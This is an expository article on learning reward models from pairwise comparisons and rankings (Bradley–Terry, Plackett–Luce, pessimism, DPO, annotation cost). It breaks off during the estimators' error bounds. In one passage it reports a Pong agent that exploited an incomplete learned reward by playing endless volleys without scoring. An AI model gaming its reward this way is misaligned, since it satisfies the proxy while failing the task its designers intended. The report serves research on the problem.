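# Learning rewards from rankings, vague human comparisons and the preferences of several agents

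## Learning a reward from pairwise comparisons

Preference-based reward learning is a way of training a computer system to behave as people want when nobody can write down a formula for what they want. A person picks the better of two samples of behaviour. A statistical model converts many such choices into a numerical score, and the system then trains to score highly. The method is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. An engineer ordinarily has to specify that reward by hand. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the approach to two research groups that introduced it independently in 2011. Researchers who train chatbots this way call it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and often cite *Deep Reinforcement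 Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) as the starting point.

One experiment in that 2017 paper taught a simulated one-legged robot, the Hopper, to do backflips. A person watched pairs of clips of the robot, each clip one or two seconds long, and marked the one they preferred in each pair. Each clip is a piece of a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions in one episode of behaviour. If the robot leaves the ground and starts to rotate in the first clip but hops and falls over in the second, the person picks the first. The pair and the person's choice are stored in a database as a *preference label*. A neural network serves as the *reward function*, which assigns a number to each state and action. Training adjusts the network until the numbers along the preferred clip tend to add up to more than those along the other. Meanwhile, ordinary reinforcement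 learning uses the network's output to train the *policy*, the rule that picks the robot's action in each state. The person then compares new clips produced by the changed policy.

The Hopper learned to flip, land upright and flip again from 900 answers, which the researchers themselves gave in under an hour. On eight simulated robotics tasks with known reward functions, a policy trained on 700 human answers performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 answers per game.

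A chatbot fits the same scheme with simpler parts. The state is the user's prompt, and the action is the whole response, which ends the episode. Labellers compare two responses to the same prompt, a reward model learns from their choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model. Kaufmann's survey lists practical advantages of keeping the reward separate from the policy: standard supervised learning can fit the reward, engineers can test it in isolation, and the policy can keep training on unlabelled episodes.

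### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from picks to numbers, one needs an assumption about how a reward produces an answer. Nearly all of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If $r(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, the probability that a person prefers $a_1$ to $a_0$ is

$$P(a_1 \succ a_0 \mid s) = \sigma\big(r(s,a_1) - r(s,a_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

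When the rewards of two options differ by 1, the better option is preferred with probability $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. For video clips, the reward of each option is the sum of the rewards along the clip.

The theory is easiest to follow for a linear reward, $r_\theta(s,a) = \langle \theta, \phi(s,a)\rangle$. Here $\phi$ is a known list of $d$ features and $\theta$ is the vector of weights to learn. (In a language model, the features can come from the network with its last layer removed.) Write $x_i = \phi(s^i,a^i_1) - \phi(s^i,a^i_0)$ for the feature difference in the $i$-th comparison, and let $y_i$ be 1 if $a_1$ won and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of $n$ answers is

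$$\ell(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^n \Big[ y_i \log \sigma(\langle\theta,x_i\rangle) + (1-y_i)\log\sigma(-\langle\theta,x_i\rangle) \Big],$$

and the maximum likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$ is the weight vector that makes this largest. An answer that agrees with a fitted gap of 1 contributes $\log 0.73 \approx -0.31$; an answer against it contributes $\log 0.27 \approx -1.31$. Disagreement among the answers is therefore what stops the fitted gap from growing. A pair that a person has compared only once has no such brake, which matters below.

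If the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, maximum likelihood recovers the true parameters as data accumulate, a consistency result that *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) credits to a long line of statistical work. However many answers are collected, though, the rewards can be recovered only up to an added constant, because the formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and adding 10 to both changes no probability. For chatbots, this constant can vary from prompt to prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, treat two reward functions as equivalent whenever their difference depends only on the prompt, because each comparison is between responses to the same prompt. This ambiguity does not harm the policy, which also chooses only among responses to the same prompt.

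Statisticians remove the ambiguity by convention, for instance by making the weights sum to zero. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that this is enough only if the comparisons link all the options, so that the graph joining each compared pair is connected. If people have compared A with B and C with D, but neither A nor B with C or D, the data don't determine the gap between A and C. *ResponseRank* (2025), a method for learning how strong preferences are, extends this condition to learned features, where one can meaningfully compare items or features only if similar training comparisons connect them.

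### How precisely the comparisons fix the reward

Connected or not is a crude test. A finer one comes from Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, who use the *comparison covariance*

$$\Sigma_D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n x_i x_i^\top .$$

This matrix measures how much the compared options differed in each direction of feature space. If one response in every pair was longer but both were equally polite, $\Sigma_D$ is large in the direction of length and zero in the direction of politeness. The data then constrain the weight on length but not the weight on politeness.

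The matrix also defines a way to measure error, $\|w\|_{\Sigma_D} = \sqrt{w^\top \Sigma_D w}$. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma_D} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\theta^*$ is the true weight vector. The left side has a concrete meaning. Squared, it equals the average squared error in the predicted reward gap over the pairs in the dataset. So the typical error on those pairs is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$: four times as many answers halve it, and four times as many features double it. The factor $C$ hides a cost that grows roughly exponentially with the largest reward gap the model allows, since a comparison with a near-certain outcome carries little information about how big the gap is.

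The guarantee applies to the pairs that people compared, but a policy searches all available actions for the highest score, including actions that rarely appear in the data.

### Coverage, and a policy that never recovers

*Coverage* is the degree to which a fixed dataset contains information about the policies the learner has to evaluate. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the effect of poor coverage with a small example that has one state, four actions with three features each, and true weights $\theta^* = (-1, 0.1, 0.9)$. The dataset holds $n-1$ comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$ and one comparison of $a_2$ with $a_3$.

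| Action | Features | True reward | Comparisons it appears in | Fitted reward if $a_2$ beats $a_3$ (large $n$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | $n-1$ | about 1.5 |
| $a_2$ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | $n$ | about 1.4 |
| $a_3$ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $a_4$ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 | about 0.1 |

The best action is $a_4$. The lone comparison is the only evidence about the first weight, whose true value is −1. Although $a_2$ is worse by a full unit, it wins that comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, no other data contradict the result, and the likelihood keeps increasing with the first weight. The fitted weight therefore rises to about 1.4, where it reaches the method's limit on the size of $\theta$. This makes the fitted rewards of $a_1$ and $a_2$ far too high. The *greedy* policy, which takes the action with the highest fitted reward, then picks one of them and loses at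 least 1 unit of reward.

More data of the same kind do not help, because every added comparison concerns $a_1$ and $a_2$. Zhu and colleagues state that the greedy policy's expected loss stays at 0.1 or more for every $n$ above one. Their proof multiplies 0.26 by 0.5 by 1. The factor of 0.5 allows for chance in the repeated comparison, and the proof justifies it only for $n$ above 500. Smaller samples seem no safer, since the lone comparison misleads just as often. The example is consistent with the error bound because the first direction has weight $1/n$ in $\Sigma_D$. An error of about 2.4 along that direction adds only about $5.6/n$ to the squared norm, so the measured error goes to zero as $n$ grows, even though the policy stays wrong.

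The remedy is *pessimism*. The learner keeps every weight vector that lies within the error bound of $\hat\theta$, values each policy by the least favourable of them, and chooses the policy whose worst case is best. For a policy $\pi$ with average features $\bar\phi_\pi$ this amounts to maximizing

$$\hat J(\pi) = \langle \hat\theta, \bar\phi_\pi - v\rangle - f\,\big\|\Sigma_D^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_\pi - v)\big\|_2 ,$$

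where $f$ is the size of the error bound and $v$ is a reference feature vector. (When $\Sigma_D$ has no inverse, one adds a small multiple of the identity matrix.) The second term is a penalty for features that the comparisons have seldom tested. In the four-action example with $v = 0$, the penalty on $a_4$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ even though $a_4$ itself never appears, because the repeated comparison of $a_1$ with $a_2$ isolates exactly the feature that $a_4$ has. The penalty on $a_1$ and $a_2$ stays roughly constant and cancels their inflated scores. The pessimistic policy's loss is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$, with high probability.

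The general theorem bounds the loss by $\sqrt{d/n}$ times the coverage term $\|\Sigma_D^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_{\pi^*} - v)\|_2$, up to constants, where $\pi^*$ is the best policy. The data therefore need to cover only that policy. Zhu and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. The vector $v$ is subtracted because comparisons give information only about differences between rewards. If every action shares a feature, comparisons cannot reveal its weight, and with $v=0$ the penalty could grow without limit because of a feature that doesn't affect the choice. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting $v$ to the most common feature vector in the data.

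They ran the four-action example 100 times at each of several values of $n$ from 10 to 500 and saw the predicted pattern. The example is constructed, but Christiano and colleagues had seen a similar failure in practice. When they trained the reward only on questions from the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and played endless volleys. The early clips had captured only part of the true reward. Their remedy was to keep asking questions as the policy changed, which a learner with a fixed dataset cannot do.

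### Staying close to a reference policy

For neural networks the exact pessimistic calculation is usually out of reach. Language-model training has a rough substitute, which keeps the policy near a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before preference training. The objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

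for prompts $x$ and responses $y$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, and $\beta$ sets the price of departing.

Recent theory suggests that this term can make explicit pessimism unnecessary. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that using the plain maximum likelihood reward comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best value of the KL objective after a number of comparisons of order $1/\varepsilon$. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy can raise or lower the reference probability of any response by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$, so it cannot put most of its probability on a response that the reference model almost never gives. The result requires the data to cover the reference policy, and the four-action dataset does not cover any reference policy that sometimes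 plays $a_4$. The required sample size also contains the factor $e^{2/\beta+1}$, which exceeds a billion at $\beta = 0.1$, so the guarantee is of little use when the penalty is weak, even if the method works well in practice.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, considers the easier target of picking only the top-ranked response and obtains an expected loss that falls exponentially in $n$. This differs from the loss that never falls below 0.1 because Kang draws the comparisons from the reference policy, so informative pairs keep recurring as the dataset grows and later answers outweigh an early misleading one. Kang also assumes that the best response beats all others by a fixed margin in every reward function under consideration. This is a strong assumption for language models, since two paraphrases of a good answer may be worth almost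 the same. Pessimism is still useful when someone else chose the comparisons and more data would repeat the same omissions.

The KL objective also permits a shortcut, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the policy on preference data without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution of the objective, $\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and solve it for the reward: $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, for a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$:

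$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the largest updates for pairs that the current policy ranks wrongly. DPO did at least as well as the two-stage method in tests on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

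### What the basic method takes for granted

Every formula above is for a question with two options. Labellers for OpenAI's InstructGPT ranked several responses to each prompt, and rankings need a more general model, such as the Plackett–Luce extension of Bradley–Terry.

The model also assumes that a person's answers stay informative however close the options are. With a reward gap of 0.1, the better option still wins 52.5% of the time, and about 1,600 answers would separate that from a coin flip by two standard errors. But a person who cannot see the difference would not favor the better option at all. Christiano and colleagues let people call two clips equal or decline to compare them. They also adjusted the model for large gaps by assuming that one answer in ten is random even then.

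Finally, this setup has only one agent. When several agents act at once, each perhaps with its own reward, the value of one agent's policy depends on what the others do. Data that cover only one good joint behaviour may not show whether any agent would gain by deviating from it.

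## Choosing what to ask: a winner, a partial ranking or a full ranking

A question can offer more than two options. In a *K-wise comparison*, an evaluator sees $K$ options at once and can name the best one, rank the best $m$, or rank all $K$. Suppose a labeller reads five replies to the same prompt, A to E. "C is best" determines the order of four pairs, because C beats each of the others, but it doesn't rank those four against each other. "C, then A" determines seven pairs, and the full ranking C, A, E, B, D determines all ten.

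More detailed rankings take more work. To name a winner, the labeller has to read every reply but only needs to remember the best one so far. To give a full ranking, the labeller also has to decide between mediocre replies, where the differences may be small and the labeller may not care which is better.

The usual statistical model for these answers is the *Plackett–Luce model*, which gives each option a positive weight $w_i = e^{r_i}$, its exponentiated reward. The probability that option $i$ wins in a set $S$ is

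$$P(i \mid S) = \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j\in S} w_j}.$$

The model generates a ranking by repeating this draw among the remaining options, first for second place, then for third, and so on. With two options, it reduces to Bradley–Terry.

### Why a bigger choice of winners saves no questions

Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model*, worked out how many questions a learner needs to find a good option among $N$. The learner chooses which $K$ options to show in each question and can base that choice on earlier answers. Every answer follows the Plackett–Luce model with fixed weights. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner must return an option that beats the best one in a pairwise comparison with probability above $\tfrac12 - \varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an option that wins just over 40% of the time against the best is good enough, which corresponds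 to a reward gap of about 0.4.

In the worst case, and ignoring constants, the learner needs at least

$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac1\delta \ \text{ questions for winners only,} \qquad \frac{N}{m\,\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac1\delta \ \text{ for an ordered top } m.$$

The winner-only bound does not depend on $K$, so showing twenty options is no better than showing two. Ranking the top $m$ options reduces the bound by a factor of $m$, and a full ranking reduces it by a factor of $K$. Saha and Gopalan also give algorithms that come within a logarithmic factor of these bounds.

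One of the algorithms, Divide-and-Battle, shows why $K$ drops out. It splits the $N$ options into $N/K$ groups, queries each group many times, keeps the most frequent winner from each, and repeats the process with those winners. Larger groups mean fewer groups, but in a group of $K$ nearly equal options, each wins only about one time in $K$, so the learner needs on the order of $K/\varepsilon^2$ queries per group to identify the better ones. Multiplying $N/K$ groups by $K/\varepsilon^2$ queries gives $N/\varepsilon^2$, whatever $K$ is.

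If each answer lists the top $m$ options, an option appears in about $m$ of every $K$ answers instead of one, and the learner needs about $1/m$ as many repeats. The algorithm then counts each listed option as having beaten everything below it. This is valid under Plackett–Luce because the odds between two options don't depend on what else is in the set, a property called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Real choices can violate this property. If two of five replies are near-paraphrases, they may split the first places between them, and counting wins then underrates both.

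The lower bound comes from a hard case in which one option is slightly better than the rest and all the others are equal. In easier cases, larger sets reduce the number of questions even when the evaluator names only a winner. In *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Saha and Gopalan, 2019), the number of questions scales with the sum of the $K$ largest weights divided by $K$, where the best option has weight 1. If every rival has weight 0.01, this ratio is about 0.5 for pairs and 0.11 for sets of ten, a more than fourfold saving. If every rival has weight 0.99, the ratio is about 0.99 for both. Asking for the best of ten video clips is therefore efficient when one robot does a backflip and nine fall over, but it saves almost nothing over comparing pairs when all ten flip about equally well.

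The same pattern holds when the goal is to rank all $N$ options. Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, again found that larger sets give essentially no gain when each answer names only the winner, while ordered answers give a gain of a factor of $m$.

These results concern a learner that estimates a separate weight for every option and can repeat a question at will. A reward model generalizes from one response to another and rarely sees the same set twice, so the totals don't carry over to it directly. A short calculation for a single question does give the same pattern, however. It uses Fisher information, which measures how sharply an answer is expected to narrow down the unknown rewards. A pick from $s$ nearly equal options has a total Fisher information of $1 - 1/s$, so a pick from two has $\tfrac12$. Adding up the places in a top-$m$ answer and dividing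 by $\tfrac12$ gives its worth in separate pairwise answers:

$$V(K,m) = 2\sum_{j=0}^{m-1}\left(1 - \frac{1}{K-j}\right).$$

Picking the winner from six options is worth 1.7 pairwise answers, and picking only a winner is never worth more than two, however many options the evaluator reads. Ranking the top three of six in order is worth 4.8 pairwise answers, and ranking all six is worth 7.1.

### How many independent comparisons a ranking contains

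Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, count more cautiously. They divide the $K$ options into $\lfloor K/2\rfloor$ pairs that share no option, so seven options make three pairs with one left over. Under Plackett–Luce, the outcomes of these pairs are independent, and each follows the Bradley–Terry formula.

This is because the Plackett–Luce model is equivalent to the evaluator adding a random error to each option's reward, drawn independently from the same Gumbel distribution, and sorting by the totals. Whether A beats B depends on the errors of A and B, and whether C beats D depends on those of C and D, so the two results are independent. "A beats B" and "A beats C" are correlated because both depend on the error of A. Among three options with equal rewards, A beats both of the others a third of the time, but would do so only a quarter of the time if the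 two results were independent.

The analyst has to choose the pairs before looking at the ranking. If they paired first place with second place afterwards, they would record a win for first place every time.

Wang and colleagues need these independent results because their algorithm estimates a trajectory's reward by comparing it many times with one fixed reference trajectory. With a $K$-wise evaluator, the algorithm could show $K/2$ copies of each trajectory and collect $K/2$ answers from one question. This reduces the number of questions by a factor of about $K$, up to the point where one question supplies all the comparisons needed. But they suspect that the benefit "might be an artifact of the PL model", since a person is unlikely to rank copies of the same two items independently. Someone who prefers A to B would presumably put every A above every B, so the $K/2$ answers would all record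 the same opinion.

Showing $K$ different options makes the question more sensible, but doesn't guarantee that the comparisons are independent. A labeller who misread the prompt or always likes the longer reply can make the same mistake in all three pairs of a six-way ranking. Asking more labellers would reduce that kind of error, but getting longer rankings from the same labeller would not.

### What a ranking costs

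If we count only disjoint pairs, a ranking of six options is worth three pairwise answers, so it saves time if the labeller can finish it in less than three times as long as one pair takes.

The count is conservative because it uses only three of the 15 pairs that the ranking settles. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025), which tests cheaper annotation schemes on simulated annotators, counts all $K(K-1)/2$ implied pairs. Treating those pairs as independent overstates the information in the ranking, because they share options. The Fisher calculation gives about seven, which is between the two counts. Three separate questions about six replies also require the labeller to read all six, but a ranking provides more information because the labeller also compares replies from different pairs.

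Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation*, directly measured how long people take to rank items. They had 408 workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk drag New York hotels into order. Each hotel had four attributes: guest rating, price, and travel times to Times Square and to the airport. Workers who ranked a whole set of $K$ hotels, with $K$ between two and ten, took about $5.33K$ seconds. In a separate experiment, workers who ordered only the top $m$ of ten took about $32.25 + 1.38m$ seconds. The table combines these fitted times with the values from the formula above.

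| Question | Time (seconds) | Worth in pairwise answers | Seconds per pairwise answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of 2 | 10.7 | 1 | 10.7 |
| Full ranking of 6 | 32.0 | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| Best of 10 | 33.6 | 1.8 | 18.7 |
| Ordered top 3 of 10 | 36.4 | 5.3 | 6.8 |
| Full ranking of 10 | 46.1 | 14.1 | 3.3 |

(The time for ten hotels comes from the top-$m$ experiment. The line for full rankings gives 53 seconds, or 3.8 per pairwise answer.)

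Asking for only the best of ten hotels gives the least value for the worker's time of any question in the table. The worker spends over half a minute reading and comparing, then reports almost none of those comparisons. Ranking two more hotels adds under three seconds and triples the value of the answer. Zhao and colleagues likewise explain that the time barely rises because workers spend most of it reading the descriptions and forming a preference, however many places they have to fill.

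Ranking six hotels takes exactly three times as long as comparing two, so the ranking only breaks even on the disjoint-pairs count. Because the fitted line passes through the origin, every even $K$ gives the same result and every odd $K$ does slightly worse. The case for ranking hotels therefore depends on the information that this cautious count leaves out.

Zhao and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a program repeatedly bought the question with the most expected information per dollar. It could ask for a comparison of two items, the best of ten or a full ranking of ten. It almost always bought the full ranking under D-optimality, a standard criterion. Under the researchers' own criterion, which targets the least certain pair, it bought more full rankings than pairs early on. It rarely asked for the best of ten under either criterion. The simulated answers came from the Plackett–Luce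 model, though, so the experiment couldn't show whether people rank ten hotels well enough to justify asking for full rankings.

Descriptions of hotels with four attributes are quick to read, but chatbot responses often aren't. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds to choose between two long responses, and only 455 seconds when they also marked the passages they liked and disliked. Apparently they spent most of that time reading the query and the responses carefully. If so, ranking six such responses would take close to three times as long as comparing two, even if the sorting itself were quick. On the cautious count, the ranking would then yield about as much information per minute as pairs, and it would yield more only if the additional comparisons were reliable.

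Two other studies suggest that people can handle richer questions without losing much time. Users in *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) answered about 15 pairwise questions a minute, compared with 8 to 10 ranking or clustering questions. A richer question took 1.5 to 1.9 times as long as a pair, below the cautious limit of two for a ranking of four. Users rated ranking as high effort slightly more often than the other formats, but it was most often their favourite. The test lasted only a minute, too short for anyone to get tired.

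Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let people sort clips of simulated robots into a preferred and an unpreferred group. In an expert evaluation, this produced 86.7% more preferences than pairwise questions did in the same time. In simulations across six robotics tasks, the final policies earned 69% more reward. Users did not order the clips within a group, so the result supports asking about many clips at once more than it supports full rankings. The 86.7% figure overstates the gain in information because it counts preferences that share clips.

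### How many options people can rank

Common advice is to ask people to rank no more than seven options. The number probably comes partly from a well-known claim in psychology, which *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) repeats, that people cannot handle more than about seven factors at once, give or take two. That claim is about how much someone can keep in mind, but a worker who drags hotels up and down a screen doesn't have to remember all of them. Zhao's workers did rank ten, though the experiment recorded their speed and not whether they would give the same order twice. Seven is a sensible, cautious limit, but there is little direct evidence that reliability drops there.

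Recent annotation studies offer some evidence on how reliable rankings are compared with pairs, but they don't settle the question. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators judged aesthetic quality by comparing pairs or scoring items from 1 to 5. The rank correlation between one annotator and the group consensus ran from 0.78 to 0.92 with pairs and from 0.71 to 0.87 with scores. Some annotators gave extreme scores 10% of the time and others 81%. A ranking avoids this problem because it has no scale for people to use differently. It may still be less reliable than a pairwise comparison, but the study can't show by how much because it compared pairs with scores, not with rankings.

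For *SP-Rank*, Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2026) asked 1,152 people about sets of four or five items. Some people picked only the top item, some picked an unordered top two or three, and some ranked the whole set. The items were countries, films and paintings with a known true order by population, box-office earnings or auction price. Neighbouring items in a set were six places apart in the true order, partly to limit the mental load. Short rankings could still lead to an inaccurate result. When Hosseini and colleagues merged one group's four-item rankings into an order of all 50 items, its correlation with the true order was 0.13 under one voting rule and 0.40 under another, where 1 is perfect. Sets of five gave better results than sets of four, and Hosseini and colleagues took this as a sign that people give more informative answers about larger sets. But the sets of five came from a list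 of 36 items instead of 50, so the improvement may have another cause.

Fatigue makes a ranking less useful because a tired labeller works more slowly and makes more arbitrary choices. Suppose one in five of the comparisons inside a long ranking becomes a coin flip, while separate pairs stay as reliable as before. For nearly equal options, the information in each comparison within the ranking falls to $0.8^2 = 0.64$ of what it was. The three disjoint pairs in a ranking of six are then worth only 1.9 separate pairwise answers. On the cautious count, which includes only those three pairs, the ranking must take less than 1.9 times as long as a single pair to be more informative per unit of time. Zhao's workers spent under six minutes on average on all their tasks, so their times are a poor guide to a full day of labelling.

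### A rule for choosing the format

A short pilot can provide most of the missing information. The same labellers compare pairs and rank sets of four to six options, and they answer some questions again later in the session to check consistency. The choice between pairs and rankings then depends on how much longer a ranking takes.

- If a ranking takes less than $\lfloor K/2\rfloor$ times as long as a pair, and repeated rankings agree about as well as repeated pairs, ask for full rankings. For six options the limit is three.
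- If it takes longer than that but less than $V(K,K)$ times as long, which is 7.1 for six options and 3.8 for four, a ranking pays only if the additional comparisons are reliable. Rankings of long responses will often fall in this range. Use them if the repeated rankings agree, and otherwise use pairs.
- If it takes longer still, use pairs.

When labellers agree about the best few options but order the rest differently each time, it is better to ask for only the top two or three, in order. This keeps most of the benefit of having them read the whole set and leaves out the least reliable part of the ranking. Asking only for the winner of a large set makes sense when one option is likely to be far ahead, or when the only available signal is a click. A full ranking of more than seven options should first pass the same consistency check at that length, both at the start of a session and late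 in it.

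## Fitting a reward model to rankings

Suppose a labeller reads replies A, B and C and ranks them in that order. Under the Plackett–Luce model, the labeller makes this ranking in two choices, first picking A from all three replies and then B from the remaining two. If the rewards are 2, 1 and 0, the exponentiated rewards are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. The choice of A then has probability $7.39/11.11 \approx 0.665$, and the choice of B over C has probability $2.72/3.72 \approx 0.731$. The probability of the whole ranking is their product, about 0.486.

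For $K$ options, write $a_{(j)}$ for the option in place $j$. The probability of the ranking is

$$P\big(a_{(1)} \succ \dots \succ a_{(K)} \mid s\big) = \prod_{j=1}^{K-1} \frac{\exp r(s,a_{(j)})}{\sum_{k=j}^{K}\exp r(s,a_{(k)})}.$$

One could also break the ranking into its three pairs and multiply their Bradley–Terry probabilities. A beats B with probability 0.731, B beats C with probability 0.731, and A beats C with probability 0.881. The product is about 0.471, which is close to 0.486, but the table shows why it is not the probability of a ranking.

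| Order | Plackett–Luce probability | Product of the three pairwise probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.486 | 0.471 |
| A, C, B | 0.179 | 0.173 |
| B, A, C | 0.216 | 0.173 |
| B, C, A | 0.029 | 0.023 |
| C, A, B | 0.066 | 0.023 |
| C, B, A | 0.024 | 0.009 |
| Total | 1 | 0.87 |

Three independent comparisons have eight possible outcomes, six of which are rankings. The other two, which account for the missing 0.13, are cycles such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

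The product is still useful for estimation because each pairwise probability in it is correct on its own. A finishes ahead of B in three of the six orders, and their Plackett–Luce probabilities add up to $0.486 + 0.179 + 0.066 = 0.731$, exactly the Bradley–Terry value. This follows from the independent random errors described earlier, since the error of C has no influence on whether A finishes ahead of B. (*Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (2016) gives an equivalent version, in which each option draws an exponential waiting time with mean $e^{-r}$ and the shortest time comes first.)

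Suppose an estimator maximizes the sum of the three pairwise log-likelihoods, averaged over the rankings. The average of the sum equals the sum of the averages, even when the terms depend on each other. Over many rankings, each pair's average is highest at the true reward gap, so the true rewards maximize all three averages at once. The estimator therefore converges to the true rewards as rankings accumulate, provided the comparisons link the options. Dependence between the pairs affects how fast the estimate converges and how much confidence to place in it, but not the values it converges to.

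This argument requires all the pairs in the ranking. Keeping only neighbouring places, first against second and second against third, introduces a bias. In the example, A is ahead of C 88% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the two are neighbours, because B tends to be between them when A wins easily.

### The two estimators

The *full-ranking estimator* and the *split estimator* both start by scoring every response in a ranking with the current reward function.

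The full-ranking estimator then goes down the ranking one place at a time. At each place it divides the exponentiated score of the response that the labeller put there by the sum over all responses not yet placed, and takes the logarithm. Training minimizes the negative of the total over $n$ rankings:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}(\theta) = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{\exp r_\theta(s^i,a^i_{(j)})}{\sum_{k=j}^{K}\exp r_\theta(s^i,a^i_{(k)})}.$$

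The split estimator lists all $K(K-1)/2$ pairs in the ranking. For each pair it subtracts the score of the lower-ranked response from the score of the higher-ranked one and applies the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{split}}(\theta) = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j<k}\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(s^i,a^i_{(j)}) - r_\theta(s^i,a^i_{(k)})\big).$$

The split loss and the full-ranking loss are identical with two options, but with three they push the scores differently. Suppose all three scores start equal and the labeller ranks A first, B second and C third. The gradient of the split loss pushes A up by 1 and C down by 1, and leaves B alone because B won once and lost once. The full-ranking loss pushes A up by 2/3, B up by 1/6 and C down by 5/6. B rises slightly because losing to A among three options lowers its score by 1/3, while beating C head to head raises it by 1/2.

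Both losses also work for an ordered top-$m$ list. The full-ranking product stops after $m$ places, and the split loss includes every pair with at least one listed option.

### How InstructGPT used its rankings

The best-known use of the split estimator is in InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 language model that preceded ChatGPT. Labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. Zhu and colleagues describe how OpenAI split each ranking into all its pairs and fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to them.

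Ouyang and colleagues, who built InstructGPT, reported that shuffling the pairs from all prompts into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass, because pairs from the same ranking are dependent. In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight pairs, so one pass could use the same response for eight separate updates. They instead treated all the pairs from one prompt as a single batch element. The network then scored each of the nine responses once, rather than scoring 72 times for 36 separate pairs. The model also did better on held-out comparisons.

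OpenAI also divided each prompt's loss by its number of pairs. Otherwise, a ranking of nine options, which has 36 pairs, would count six times as much as a ranking of four, which has six. The correction probably goes too far. When the options are nearly equal, the most precise weighting divides the sum over the pairs in a ranking of $K$ options by $K+1$. This gives each pair in a ranking of nine half the weight of a pair in a ranking of four, while OpenAI's weighting gives it one sixth. The full-ranking loss avoids the problem because it doesn't involve choosing a weight for pairs.

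Batching changes the order of the updates, but the pairs are still dependent. It also isn't a reason to prefer splitting the ranking into pairs, because the full-ranking loss can use the same nine scores. Computing either loss from those scores takes very little computation.

### Error bounds and asymptotic variance

Zhu and colleagues analysed both estimators for a linear reward. Their error measure uses the comparison covariance $\Sigma_D$, which now averages over all pairs within all rankings. Let $L$ be the largest length of a feature vector, $B$ the largest length allowed for the weight vector, and $\lambda$ a small positive number added to the diagonal of $\Sigma_D$. Their Theorems 4.1 and 4.2 state that, each with probability at least $1-\delta$,

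$$\|\hat\theta_{\text{full}}-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma_D+\lambda I} \le C\sqrt{\frac{K^4\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{\gamma_{\text{full}}^2\,n}+\lambda B^2},$$

$$\|\hat\theta_{\text{split}}-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma_D+\lambda I} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma_{\text{split}}^2\,n}+\lambda B^2},$$

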